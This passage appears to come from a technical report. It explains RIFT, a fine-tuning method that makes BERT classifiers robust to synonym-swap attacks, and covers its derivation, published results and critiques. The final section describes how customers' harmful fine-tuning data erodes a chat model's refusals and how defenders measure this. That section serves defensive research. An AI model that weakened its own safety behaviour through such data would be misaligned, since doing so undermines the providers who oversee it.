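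L_info = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, tⱼ) ] − log N.

The first part is an ordinary cross-entropy with N candidates in place of labels. Random guessing would give a cross-entropy of log N, so −L_info measures how much better the matching is than guessing. Averaged over batches, −L_info never exceeds I(S;T | Y). Researchers usually call this loss InfoNCE, the name van den Oord and colleagues gave it in 2018.

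The best possible score is the logarithm of p(t | s, y) / p(t | y), which compares how likely the pretrained features t are with and without knowing s (adding any amount that depends only on s makes no difference). To prove the bound, Dong and colleagues substitute this ratio into the loss and replace the sum over the N − 1 wrong candidates with its expected value, N − 1. They write this step as an equality, but it is an approximation in a finite batch, and the error is in the wrong direction to prove the bound. The step comes from the 2018 derivation, and Poole and colleagues were the first to prove the bound without it, assuming only that the examples are independent. Their argument applies within each class, so Dong and colleagues' conclusion holds.

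### The score function and its temperature

RIFT scores a pair by the angle between two vectors:

f(s, t) = (1/τ) · cos( g₁(s), g₂(t) ).

Here g₁ and g₂ are small neural networks that project the features into a shared space. Each label has its own pair of projections, which start from random weights and train along with the rest of the model. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

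The projections allow the features to change. If fine-tuning moves a distinction from one of the 768 numbers to another, g₁ can learn to read it from the new position. The projections also help with BERT's summary vector, which means little before fine-tuning, because g₂ can learn which parts of that vector are worth matching. The finished classifier doesn't use the projections or the frozen model, so it runs as fast as one trained without RIFT.

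The temperature τ controls how much a difference in angle matters. Dong and colleagues set it to 0.2, which stretches the scores to a range of −5 to 5. Suppose a batch has 32 reviews and the features are well matched, with a cosine of 1 for the right candidate and 0 for all the others. At a temperature of 1, the right candidate would get a probability of only 8%, and the cross-entropy would be 2.52 nats. At 0.2, the probability would be 83% and the cross-entropy 0.19 nats. Much lower temperatures have a drawback, because the gradient then depends almost entirely on the one or two wrong candidates closest to the right one.

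### A batch of three reviews

Suppose a batch has three positive reviews. One has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own pretrained features, and 0.4 and 0.2 with those of the other two. Dividing these similarities by 0.2 gives scores of 4, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. The right candidate's probability is 54.6/64.7, or 84%, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17 nats. Guessing at random would give ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

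If further training makes the features drift so that the similarities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the right candidate is still the closest, but by only 0.1.

| | Similarity to own pretrained features | Similarity to the others | Probability of the right match | Cross-entropy | ln 3 − cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 84% | 0.17 nats | 0.93 nats |
| After drift | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 51% | 0.68 nats | 0.42 nats |

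If the other two reviews give similar values, the last column is this batch's estimate of the bound on I(S;T | Y). An estimate from a single batch can be too high by chance, because the guarantee covers only the average over many batches.

The loss also pushes the right candidate's similarity up about three times as strongly after the drift. Its gradient with respect to that similarity is (p − 1)/τ, where p is the candidate's probability. This is −0.78 before the drift and −2.47 after it.

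The loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. If all three had fallen by 0.3, to 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, the loss would have stayed at 0.17. RIFT's term therefore constrains the features less than a penalty on distance would. The new features can end up far from the old ones as long as each review remains easier to match with itself than with the others.

### The ceiling on the bound

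The bound cannot exceed log N, however good the features are, because picking one candidate out of N resolves at most log N nats of uncertainty. This limit is 1.10 nats for three reviews, 3.47 for 32 and 4.79 for 120. Poole and colleagues describe the bound as loose whenever the true mutual information is higher than log N.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that it falls short even below the ceiling. For a true mutual information of I nats, their result limits the bound to

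I − ln( 1 + (e^I − 1)/N ).

With 32 reviews and a true value of 3 nats, the bound cannot exceed 2.53. It approaches the true value as N grows but never reaches it for any finite N. Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. With an ideal score function, it measures how much information the batch provides about which candidate is the right one.

Dong and colleagues note that larger batches tighten the bound but that the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the batch size, N. At the sizes they used, scoring adds little computation, because 32 reviews make 1,024 pairs and scoring a pair takes far less computation than running BERT. Searching for an adversarial rewording of each extra review takes more computation than scoring the extra pairs. Dong and colleagues suggest storing features from earlier batches to supply more candidates.

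### The full loss

RIFT's complete loss is

L = −log q(y | s) + β · KL( q(· | s) ‖ q(· | ŝ) ) + α · L_r-info.

Here ŝ is the feature vector that the model in training computes from the altered review x̂. L_r-info is the contrastive loss above with ŝᵢ in place of sᵢ, so it trains the model to match its features of an altered review with frozen BERT's features of the original. The new weight, α, controls how strongly training favours retaining pretrained features. When α is zero, the method is plain adversarial fine-tuning.

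On film reviews, α is 0.1 and β is 10, so retention has little influence at the start. In the earlier example of a review with inconsistent predictions, the first two terms came to 5.6, and a matching cross-entropy of 0.68 nats adds only 0.07. Once the model predicts consistently and the divergence has fallen to 0.01, the robustness term is 0.1, about the same size as the retention term. A term's size is only a rough guide to its effect on the weights, which depends on the gradients, but RIFT probably matters most in the later stages of training, which is also when a model without it would have drifted furthest.

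### The algorithm

Dong and colleagues give the procedure as a short loop. In words, a training run goes as follows.

1. Load the pretrained weights into two copies of BERT and freeze one of them. Give the classification layers and the projections random weights.
2. Pick a label at random, then draw N reviews that have this label.
3. For each review, search the allowed substitutions for the version that changes the current model's prediction most.
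4. Run the model in training on the original and altered reviews, and the frozen copy on the originals only.
5. Compute the full loss and update the trained copy of BERT, the classification layers and the projections together.
6. Return to step 2 with a new label and new reviews, and stop when training converges.

Because of step 2, every batch contains a single class. An update on 32 positive reviews pushes the classifier towards predicting "positive" for every review, and a later update on negative reviews pushes it back. The low learning rate and the optimiser's averaging over recent steps should keep these swings small. A developer could instead draw mixed batches and match reviews only within each class. With a batch of 32, each review would then have about 16 candidates, which would lower the ceiling from 3.47 to 2.77 nats.

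The search in step 3 looks for rewordings that change the prediction, because Dong and colleagues want a robust classifier. The retention term therefore trains on rewordings that are hard for the classifier, which aren't necessarily the hardest for retention. Some other rewording might disturb the retained features much more without changing the prediction, but RIFT doesn't search for it.

### Why the matching stays within one label

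A simpler method would maximise I(S;T) and draw the N candidates from all the reviews. Dong and colleagues give two reasons against it.

One reason to match each review only against candidates with the same label is that the two parts of the objective would otherwise overlap. In a batch that is half positive and half negative, knowing a review's sentiment rules out half of the candidates, which lowers the matching loss by about 0.69 nats. Learning sentiment would therefore reduce both the classification loss and the matching loss. When all the candidates have the same label, only other information about the review lowers the matching loss.

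The other reason for matching within each label is that a contrastive loss not only brings matching vectors together but also spreads all the others out as evenly as possible, because crowded vectors are hard to tell apart. Classification works best when positive and negative reviews sit in separate regions with a gap between them, and spreading the features evenly over the whole space tends to fill that gap. When matching is done within each label, the loss never compares a positive review with a negative one, so it spreads the reviews out within each class and leaves the distance between the classes to the classifier.

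Spreading examples within a class is itself useful. The retention term rewards the model for keeping two positive reviews apart, which cross-entropy alone does not do. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the conditional version was more accurate under attack than the simpler one in every comparison.

### Why the frozen model reads only clean text

The frozen copy gets only the original reviews, which are close enough to its pretraining data, books and Wikipedia, for BERT to handle. Altered reviews look little like that data, so their features would be a poor target. Dong and colleagues compare this with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the inputs should resemble the teacher's training data. The comparison is only partial, because a distilled student should match its teacher's outputs, while RIFT needs a model that differs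 from pretrained BERT. SecPO also gives its reference model inputs without the attack, whereas Xing and colleagues gave frozen CLIP the altered images.

Giving the frozen model clean inputs also reduces the computation needed for training. The original reviews never change, so a developer can run frozen BERT on each one once and store the results. For the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, with 768 four-byte numbers each, the stored features take up about 77 megabytes. The matching could then use thousands of stored candidates per review instead of the 31 others in the batch, which would considerably raise the upper limit on the mutual information estimate.

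### Published settings and cost

Dong and colleagues trained the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa with these settings:

| Setting | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on robustness (β) | 10 | 5 |
| Weight on retention (α) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Temperature (τ) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Batch size (N) | 32 | 120 |
| Ceiling on the bound (log N) | 3.47 nats | 4.79 nats |
| Longest input | 300 tokens | 80 tokens |
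| Longest training | 20 epochs | 20 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Cost of training one model | about 10 GPU-hours | about 40 GPU-hours |

The GPU was an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. SNLI has more than twenty times as many training examples as IMDB, but its sentences are much shorter, so training takes only about four times as long. Dong and colleagues don't report how long adversarial fine-tuning takes without RIFT. RIFT probably adds little training time, since the frozen model needs one pass per review, while the search for a bad rewording needs about ten forward and ten backward passes.

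Two details are easy to miss when reproducing the method. Dong and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.0002 on the task-specific layers and none on BERT itself. They also split the text into words first and changed RoBERTa's tokeniser to produce one token per word, so that substituting a word never changes the length of the input. This probably makes the input slightly different from RoBERTa's pretraining data. Their code page, *RIFT NeurIPS2021*, provides a PyTorch implementation with a training script.

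### Can a model that forgets still keep all the information?

The derivation treats forgetting as a loss of mutual information between the new features and the old ones. A serious objection is that fine-tuning can rearrange the features in any way without lowering this quantity, I(S;T | Y), as long as the model in training is injective, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same output. An injective model's features for a review identify that review exactly, and therefore determine frozen BERT's features for it, so I(S;T | Y) is as high as it can be.

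The IMDB training set has 12,500 reviews in each class. If reviews are drawn at random from this set and no two have the same features in either model, I(S;T | Y) is ln 12,500, or 9.43 nats. Fine-tuning doesn't change this value, however much the model forgets, as long as the features remain distinct. In the batch of three, the drift that reduced the bound from 0.93 to 0.42 nats could therefore have happened without any loss of information.

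Recent work suggests that real language models are injective. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and are the type behind most chat assistants. The three-step proof covers the map from a prompt to the vector at its last token.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a function of the model's weights. The components of these models are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two vectors differ. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. Training does not produce collisions either, because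 a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with zero volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length and finitely many training steps, so the result holds for all of them at once.

They also looked for collisions in about five billion comparisons between the vectors of 100,000 prompts, and found none in any of the models. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

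The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, or AdamW, the optimiser that Dong and colleagues used. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective up to each layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the training result to optimisers like Adam, assuming exact arithmetic and no gradient clipping. BERT is made of the same kinds of smooth components, so it is probably injective on ordinary text too, but these papers do not prove it.

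If it is, a random network would be just as good a reference model as pretrained BERT by the measure that RIFT is meant to maximise. A transformer with random weights is also injective, so its features contain everything about a review that pretrained BERT's do. The benefit of pretraining must come from how it arranges the features, for example by placing "terrible" near "horrific", and mutual information ignores that arrangement. The control with a randomly initialised reference network, described earlier as part of a measuring protocol, is therefore especially relevant to RIFT.

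### What the contrastive loss seems to reward

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that features can become more useful without an increase in mutual information. They cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained one network on the top halves and another on the bottom halves, using a contrastive loss to match the halves of the same digit. Both networks were invertible by design, so the true mutual information between their outputs could not change. The contrastive estimate of it still rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the features to recognise the digits.

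Tschannen and colleagues then trained a network of the same invertible design to make the linear classifier's job as hard as possible. The classifier did worse on the network's output than the roughly 85% it achieved on raw pixels, even though no information was lost. They compare this to saving an image as a PNG file, which is lossless, though a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits.

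So the contrastive loss can improve features, but for reasons other than the amount of information in them. Two more of their experiments support this. More flexible score functions, which can only tighten the bounds, led to worse features than simple ones. And when they trained two types of network to the same value of the bound, one learned clearly better features. Similarly, Ryu and colleagues modified InfoNCE to estimate mutual information much more accurately, but the features it learned were no more useful. A larger store of candidates for RIFT might therefore raise the bound without making the classifier more robust.

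Tschannen and colleagues suggest viewing the contrastive loss as metric learning, which trains a network to place related items closer together than unrelated ones. This describes RIFT well, because its loss is low when a small projection and a comparison of angles are enough to match an altered review with the original. The loss therefore depends on how accessible the old distinctions are, and a two-layer classifier needs them to be accessible. This also fits Filus and colleagues' finding that much of what looks like forgetting in image networks is a loss of access.

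A weaker form of the information account can be defended. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a real network has rounding errors and, during training, dropout, so two reviews whose features differ by a tiny amount can't be told apart in practice. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a similar standard, counting a model as invertible if someone can find a way to invert it in practice. By that standard, models do lose information. Von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits, but he found a few at 4 bits, and the hardest pairs of prompts became more difficult to separate as the text got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt exactly, but their program needs the vectors at every position. RIFT uses only a single vector, and they leave efficient recovery from one vector to future work.

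Even this version does not match what the loss does. Tschannen and colleagues initialised one network to nearly copy its input, which preserves everything, and added the same random noise to both halves of each image. As the network trained under the contrastive loss, it became steadily harder to invert, apparently because it was suppressing much of the noise. A robust classifier should similarly discard information about which word a reviewer chose, ideally giving "terrible" and "horrific" the same features. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the tension when they discuss work by Fischer and Alemi that makes image classifiers more robust by restricting information. They reply that restriction may discard robust features along with the spurious ones.

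If RIFT works by making reviews easy to match, the choice of candidates matters a lot. Among 32 random positive reviews, the actors' names or the film's subject will often identify the right one, and synonym swaps mostly don't change these details. The model could then keep the matching loss low without retaining much of what BERT learned about synonyms. Candidates that discuss the same film would be a harder test. Tschannen and colleagues note that, in speech, van den Oord and colleagues learned better features when the wrong candidates came from the same speaker as the right one. Tschannen and colleagues also prove that when candidates are dependent in this way, the contrastive estimate is in general no longer a lower bound on mutual information, so a developer who tried this with RIFT would lose Dong and colleagues' guarantee.

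## What the RIFT experiments found and how far they reach

Models trained with RIFT withstood attack better than the alternatives in every comparison that Dong and colleagues published, whatever RIFT's extra loss preserves. But the improvement is small compared with the gain from adversarial fine-tuning alone, and the tests cover two small models, two tasks and one list of substitute words.

### Five ways of training and two attacks

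Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB and SNLI using five methods. These were ordinary fine-tuning, the adversarial baseline ASCC, and ASCC with one of three additions: a pull towards the pretrained weights, Mixout, or RIFT's retention term. All four adversarial methods give robustness the same weight on a given dataset.

They then attacked each model with two programs on 1,000 random test examples per dataset. The Genetic attack, their name for Alzantot and colleagues' method, keeps 60 altered versions of a text and, for up to 40 rounds, combines and changes those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label. PWWS ranks the words by how much the model relies on them and how much the best substitute for each lowers that confidence, then replaces them in that order without changing earlier replacements.

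Both attacks take substitutes from Alzantot and colleagues' list, but the Genetic attack also uses a language model to screen out those that read badly in context. PWWS has no such screen, so it has more words to choose from. This probably explains why PWWS, though a simpler search, lowers the robustly trained models' accuracy more than the Genetic attack does.

### Robust accuracy

The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

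| Model, task and attack | Ordinary | ASCC | ASCC, pull towards pretrained weights | ASCC, Mixout | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB, Genetic | 38.1 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 40.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, Genetic | 42.1 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | 45.6 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| BERT, SNLI, Genetic | 40.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
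| BERT, SNLI, PWWS | 19.4 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, Genetic | 43.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, PWWS | 20.4 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 81.1 |

In the first row, ASCC scores 36.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and RIFT adds another 2.4, so adversarial training accounts for about 94% of the total gain. Across the table, RIFT's advantage over ASCC ranges from 0.9 to 3.2 points.

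Dong and colleagues report margins of 0.2 to 1.2 points for the ASCC and RIFT scores but do not say how many training runs the margins are based on. The gains of about three points for RoBERTa on IMDB are well outside the margins, but the 0.9-point gain for RoBERTa on SNLI could be chance. RIFT scores higher in all eight rows, which is better evidence than any single row, although the rows are not independent because both attacks target the same trained models.

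The pull towards pretrained weights did worse than plain ASCC under the Genetic attack in all four settings, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Under PWWS, it helped on IMDB and hurt on SNLI. These losses are strange because Dong and colleagues chose the pull's strength for the best robustness, and a very weak pull would have matched plain ASCC. They may have tried only a few strengths, or the differences may be noise, so the result is weak evidence against regularisers that act on weights. Mixout never did worse than ASCC, but it added at most 0.7 points.

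### Clean accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning made all of these models worse at labelling unaltered text. This table also gives percentages.

| Method | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, IMDB | BERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 94.9 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| ASCC | 78.1 or 74.6 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| ASCC, pull towards pretrained weights | 76.6 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 85.9 |
| ASCC, Mixout | 77.8 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
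| RIFT | 78.3 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 87.9 |

Dong and colleagues give two accuracies for BERT with ASCC on IMDB without an attack. They report 74.6% where they compare methods, but 78.1% where they vary α, the weight on retention, and set it to 0, which is the same method. The higher figure is more plausible because this model scored 74.8% under the Genetic attack, and no model can do better under attack than on the same examples without one, though the two scores may come from different samples. In the ASCC paper, Dong and colleagues also report 77.5% for BERT with this method.

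The choice changes RIFT's gain in clean accuracy from 3.7 points to 0.2. If the gain is 0.2, BERT loses 15 points on IMDB in adversarial fine-tuning and RIFT recovers almost none of them. RoBERTa loses 14.8 points and RIFT recovers 4.1. So for BERT, either RIFT retains only a small part of what the model would otherwise forget, or most of the loss has a cause other than forgetting, such as the heavy weight on making predictions agree.

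Whether such a model is worth using also depends on how often attacks happen. On IMDB, BERT with RIFT is 14.8 points less accurate than ordinary BERT on clean reviews but 39.1 points more accurate under the Genetic attack. If all mistakes are equally bad, RIFT is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 27% of the reviews. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the threshold is 8%.

### Varying the retention weight

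Dong and colleagues trained BERT with several values of α:

| Task | α | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| IMDB | 0.05 | 78.4% | 76.5% | 69.2% |
| IMDB | 0.1 | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| IMDB | 0.3 | 78.3% | 76.2% | 69.5% |
| SNLI | 0 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| SNLI | 0.5 | 80.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| SNLI | 0.7 | 80.4% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| SNLI | 1.0 | 80.6% | 77.3% | 73.2% |

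Every value above zero improved robust accuracy, so the gain does not depend on a single setting. But the main published result for each task is the best one, so the published gain is somewhat larger than a developer should expect. On IMDB under the Genetic attack, the gain averages 1.8 points over the three positive values, compared with 2.4 for the best value.

The same concern applies to the choice of checkpoint. Dong and colleagues stopped training "according to best robust accuracy", but neither the paper nor the code page, *RIFT NeurIPS2021*, says which examples or attack they used to measure it. If they used the 1,000 test examples, all the adversarial results are too high. Much of that error would cancel out in comparisons between methods, since all of them used the same stopping rule, but some would remain because plain ASCC had no retention setting to tune.

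### Matching within a label

The test of conditioning on labels is more informative about how RIFT works. Dong and colleagues compared RIFT, which matches each example only against others with the same label, to a version that matches each example against all examples.

| Model, task and attack | ASCC | Matching across all labels | Matching within a label (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB, Genetic | 74.8% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
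| RoBERTa, IMDB, Genetic | 70.3% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| BERT, SNLI, Genetic | 75.7% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| BERT, SNLI, PWWS | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, Genetic | 82.6% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, PWWS | 79.9% | 79.4% | 81.1% |

Both versions reward the model for keeping its features matched to the pretrained ones, but on SNLI, matching across all labels did slightly worse than plain ASCC in three of the four comparisons. Retaining pretrained features was therefore not enough to help there. The gain also depended on how the loss arranged examples within and between classes. This supports Dong and colleagues' argument for conditioning but makes it harder to attribute the gain to retention alone.

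### A control for retention

Dong and colleagues plot the features of 500 reviews in two dimensions to show how the different losses arrange them, but they don't directly measure which pretrained features survive. They infer retention from the better accuracy. But a contrastive loss could improve accuracy without retaining any pretrained features, by spreading out examples within a class and pulling each altered text towards its original.

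The control described earlier, a frozen reference model with random weights, would separate these effects. It still gives each review its own fixed target, so the model being fine-tuned has to recognise an altered review as a version of the original. Any gain that remains would come from contrastive regularisation, not from retained knowledge of language.

A second control could match the altered review's features with the trained model's own features for the original, to show how much of the gain comes just from making the two versions agree. The developer would need to tune α separately for each kind of target, since the best value for pretrained BERT may work poorly for the others. Testing three values of α with five random seeds for each of the two controls would take 30 runs, or about 300 GPU-hours on IMDB at the published training time.

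RIFT retains features from ordinary BERT, which may not be the right reference model. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu et al., 2024) found that robust fine-tuning of image models needs a pretrained model that is already adversarially robust. If the same holds for language models, a reference model pretrained on adversarial inputs should help more.

### Robustness to a known list of words

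The attacks in the RIFT paper use substitutes that the defender knows in advance. A model can learn to resist a known list without much knowledge of language. On IMDB, the LSTM trained with ASCC did better than BERT with RIFT on clean text and under both attacks, despite BERT's pretraining. Under PWWS, the LSTM scored 77.1% and BERT scored 70.1%. On SNLI, however, RoBERTa with RIFT scored 83.5% under the Genetic attack, compared with 76.3% for ASCC with the best of the small models in the earlier paper.

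Two other experiments in the ASCC paper suggest why the LSTM does so well. Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors from a model trained with ASCC and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the Genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard word vectors. Much of the protection was therefore in the vectors. A cruder defence treats all words that the list connects, even indirectly, as one word. It scored 71.3% on IMDB with or without an attack.

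Later benchmarks have tested ASCC, though not RIFT, against attackers who use other words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, gave the attackers and the defenders different synonym lists. They also limited the attacks to 10% of the words in an IMDB review and 50 substitutes per word, and required the altered text to stay similar to the original. Besides TextFooler, they used TextBugger, which can also alter characters, and BERT-Attack, in which BERT proposes words that fit the context. These are their results for BERT on IMDB:

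| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

ASCC still helps, but far less than in Dong and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a collection of news articles to find out how much the list matters. Under TextFooler, ASCC's accuracy was 39.0% when trained with the attacker's list and 28.2% when trained with a different one. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so using the attacker's list in training accounted for more than half of ASCC's 19.9-point gain.

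FreeLB++ does better without a synonym list. Like FreeLB, it searches around the word embeddings, but it takes more search steps and doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. It also has no reference model, yet its clean accuracy is about a point higher than undefended BERT's. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore produce substantial robustness without the large loss of clean accuracy that ASCC causes.

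*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) follows the same limits and reports only 15.1% for BERT with ASCC on IMDB under PWWS, compared with 68.3% in the RIFT paper. The word list is probably not the only reason for this gap. The retrained ASCC models in both later benchmarks had a clean accuracy of about 88%, ten points above the original, which suggests that their adversarial training was weaker.

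RIFT's advantage over ASCC might shrink or grow under such attacks. It should grow if RIFT retains general knowledge of language, because pretrained features cover words that are not on the defender's list. Testing RIFT against an unfamiliar list would therefore also test Dong and colleagues' explanation for why it works. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu et al., 2023) describes an unrelated method for image classifiers with nearly the same name, RiFT, so its results are not evidence about RIFT.

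### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

A model can have high accuracy under attack because it is robust or because the attack program failed to find effective changes. Li and colleagues show this with SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the results. SAFER's accuracy on news articles under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted their votes. Changing one word rarely changes the vote count, so the count gives TextFooler little information for choosing substitutions. Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores when testing a defence.

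The Genetic attack and PWWS also depend on changes in the model's confidence, and the loss in ASCC and RIFT trains the model to keep its predictions steady when the wording changes. Some of the measured robustness could therefore reflect errors that the attacks missed. On SNLI, a developer could settle this by trying every allowed combination of substitutes. With an average of about 1,800 versions per example, 1,000 examples need about 1.8 million predictions, a modest amount of computation for BERT.

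Attacks can also succeed by changing a text's meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes a defence that adds some data augmentation to BERT's training, and tests it against a version of TextFooler with tighter similarity rules. The attack's success rate fell far below the published values, and fell further as the rules became stricter. A defence tested under loose rules may score well by ignoring changes that a careful reader would notice.

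### What has replaced the RIFT benchmark

Researchers now usually run standard attacks from TextAttack, an open-source library. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, uses TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS with the library's default settings. Wang and Lin's *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) presents a successor to Li and colleagues' benchmark. The new benchmark covers six datasets, including paraphrase and commonsense questions, and uses every test example instead of a sample. It leaves out ASCC and similar methods because a defender should not rely on knowing the attacker's synonyms.

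TTSO++, the best method in this benchmark, adjusts the model's confidence during training through a temperature similar to the one in RIFT's matching loss, without searching for adversarial examples. On single-sentence film reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3% with no loss of clean accuracy, while FreeLB reached 8.6%. Training RoBERTa on these reviews with TTSO++ took 1.1 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while the adversarial methods took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long.

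TTSO++ acts on confidence, so it needs the same check as SAFER. Wang and Lin warn of an "illusion of robustness" in badly calibrated models, whose extreme confidence keeps an attack from finding useful directions, and they present temperature scaling during training as a remedy. A developer could test for this illusion by rescaling the model's confidence before running the attack.

The newer benchmark uses TextAttack's attacks, which all date from before 2021. Wang and Lin exclude chat-style models from it because the ones they tried were less accurate than BERT on clean classification tasks. None of these results shows whether RIFT would help a large model that writes text, and all of them concern attackers who choose only the inputs. *LoX* (2025) classes RIFT as a defence applied during fine-tuning, which makes it unsuitable when the attacker controls the fine-tuning.

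### A checklist for claims about forgetting and robustness

These questions apply to any claim that a method "prevents forgetting and improves robustness".

1. How much does the method add to adversarial training alone? A comparison with an undefended model gives the new part credit for the whole gain.
2. What happens to clean accuracy, compared with ordinary fine-tuning? Work out how common attacks would have to be for the method to reduce the total number of mistakes.
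3. Did the attacker use words that the defender had not trained on? Misspellings are worth testing too. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) uses five attacks, two of which alter characters.
4. Does an example count as robust only if it survives every attack? Separate scores of 77% and 70% are compatible with a combined score well below 70%.
5. Could the attack have got stuck? Look for a test that does not depend on the model's confidence, such as trying all the substitutions on short texts.
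6. Do the altered texts keep their meaning? Ask for human checks, or for results under stricter similarity rules.
7. Which data did the researchers use to choose the checkpoint and the settings? It should be separate from the test examples, and every method should get a similar amount of tuning.
8. Is the gain larger than chance variation? At 75% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.4 points. Comparing methods on the same examples reduces this uncertainty, but variation between training runs adds to it.
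9. Did anyone measure the features, for example with probes on both original and altered sentences?
10. Does a reference model with random weights give the same gain? If so, the method may be useful, but it does not work by preventing forgetting.
11. Do the numbers agree with each other? The same model should have the same score in every table, and its robust accuracy should not exceed its clean accuracy on the same examples.

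## When a provider trains on data from an untrusted customer

Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, fine-tune language models as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a model on them and usually runs it on its own computers. Because the provider controls the training procedure, it can defend against an untrusted customer during fine-tuning, for example with a retention regulariser. The provider mainly wants the model to keep refusing dangerous requests after it has learned the customer's task.

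Researchers usually assume that some of the customer's examples pair a harmful request with an answer that complies, and that the rest are ordinary task examples. The customer may include the harmful ones deliberately or by accident. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) explain that filtering is not enough because a filter can miss reworded or disguised examples, privacy rules or contracts may prevent the provider from inspecting everything, and data that is not overtly harmful can also weaken refusals. The fine-tuned model still does the customer's task well, so a provider that measures only task accuracy will not notice the damage.

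To measure safety, most of these studies send the finished model harmful requests and calculate the share of answers that another model flags as unsafe. They call this share the harmful score, another name for the attack success rate.

### Losing refusals as a form of forgetting

A chat model learns language in pretraining and learns to refuse harmful requests in later safety training. If the provider then fine-tunes it on film reviews, the updates can change weights that refusals depend on, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the ones addition facts when it learned the twos. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting.

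Harmless datasets differ a lot in how much they weaken a model's safety training. *LoX* fine-tuned copies of one safety-trained Llama-2-7B model on different datasets. The attack success rate was 11% after training on school maths problems, 32% after Alpaca and 52% after Dolly, both collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Training on a wholly harmful dataset gave 63%, not much more than Dolly.

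Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, looked for the cause in the gradients of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They treated the weight changes from safety training as a "safety direction" in each layer, then measured whether new examples pushed the weights along or against it. In the earlier half of the network, harmful examples and maths problems both pushed against it.

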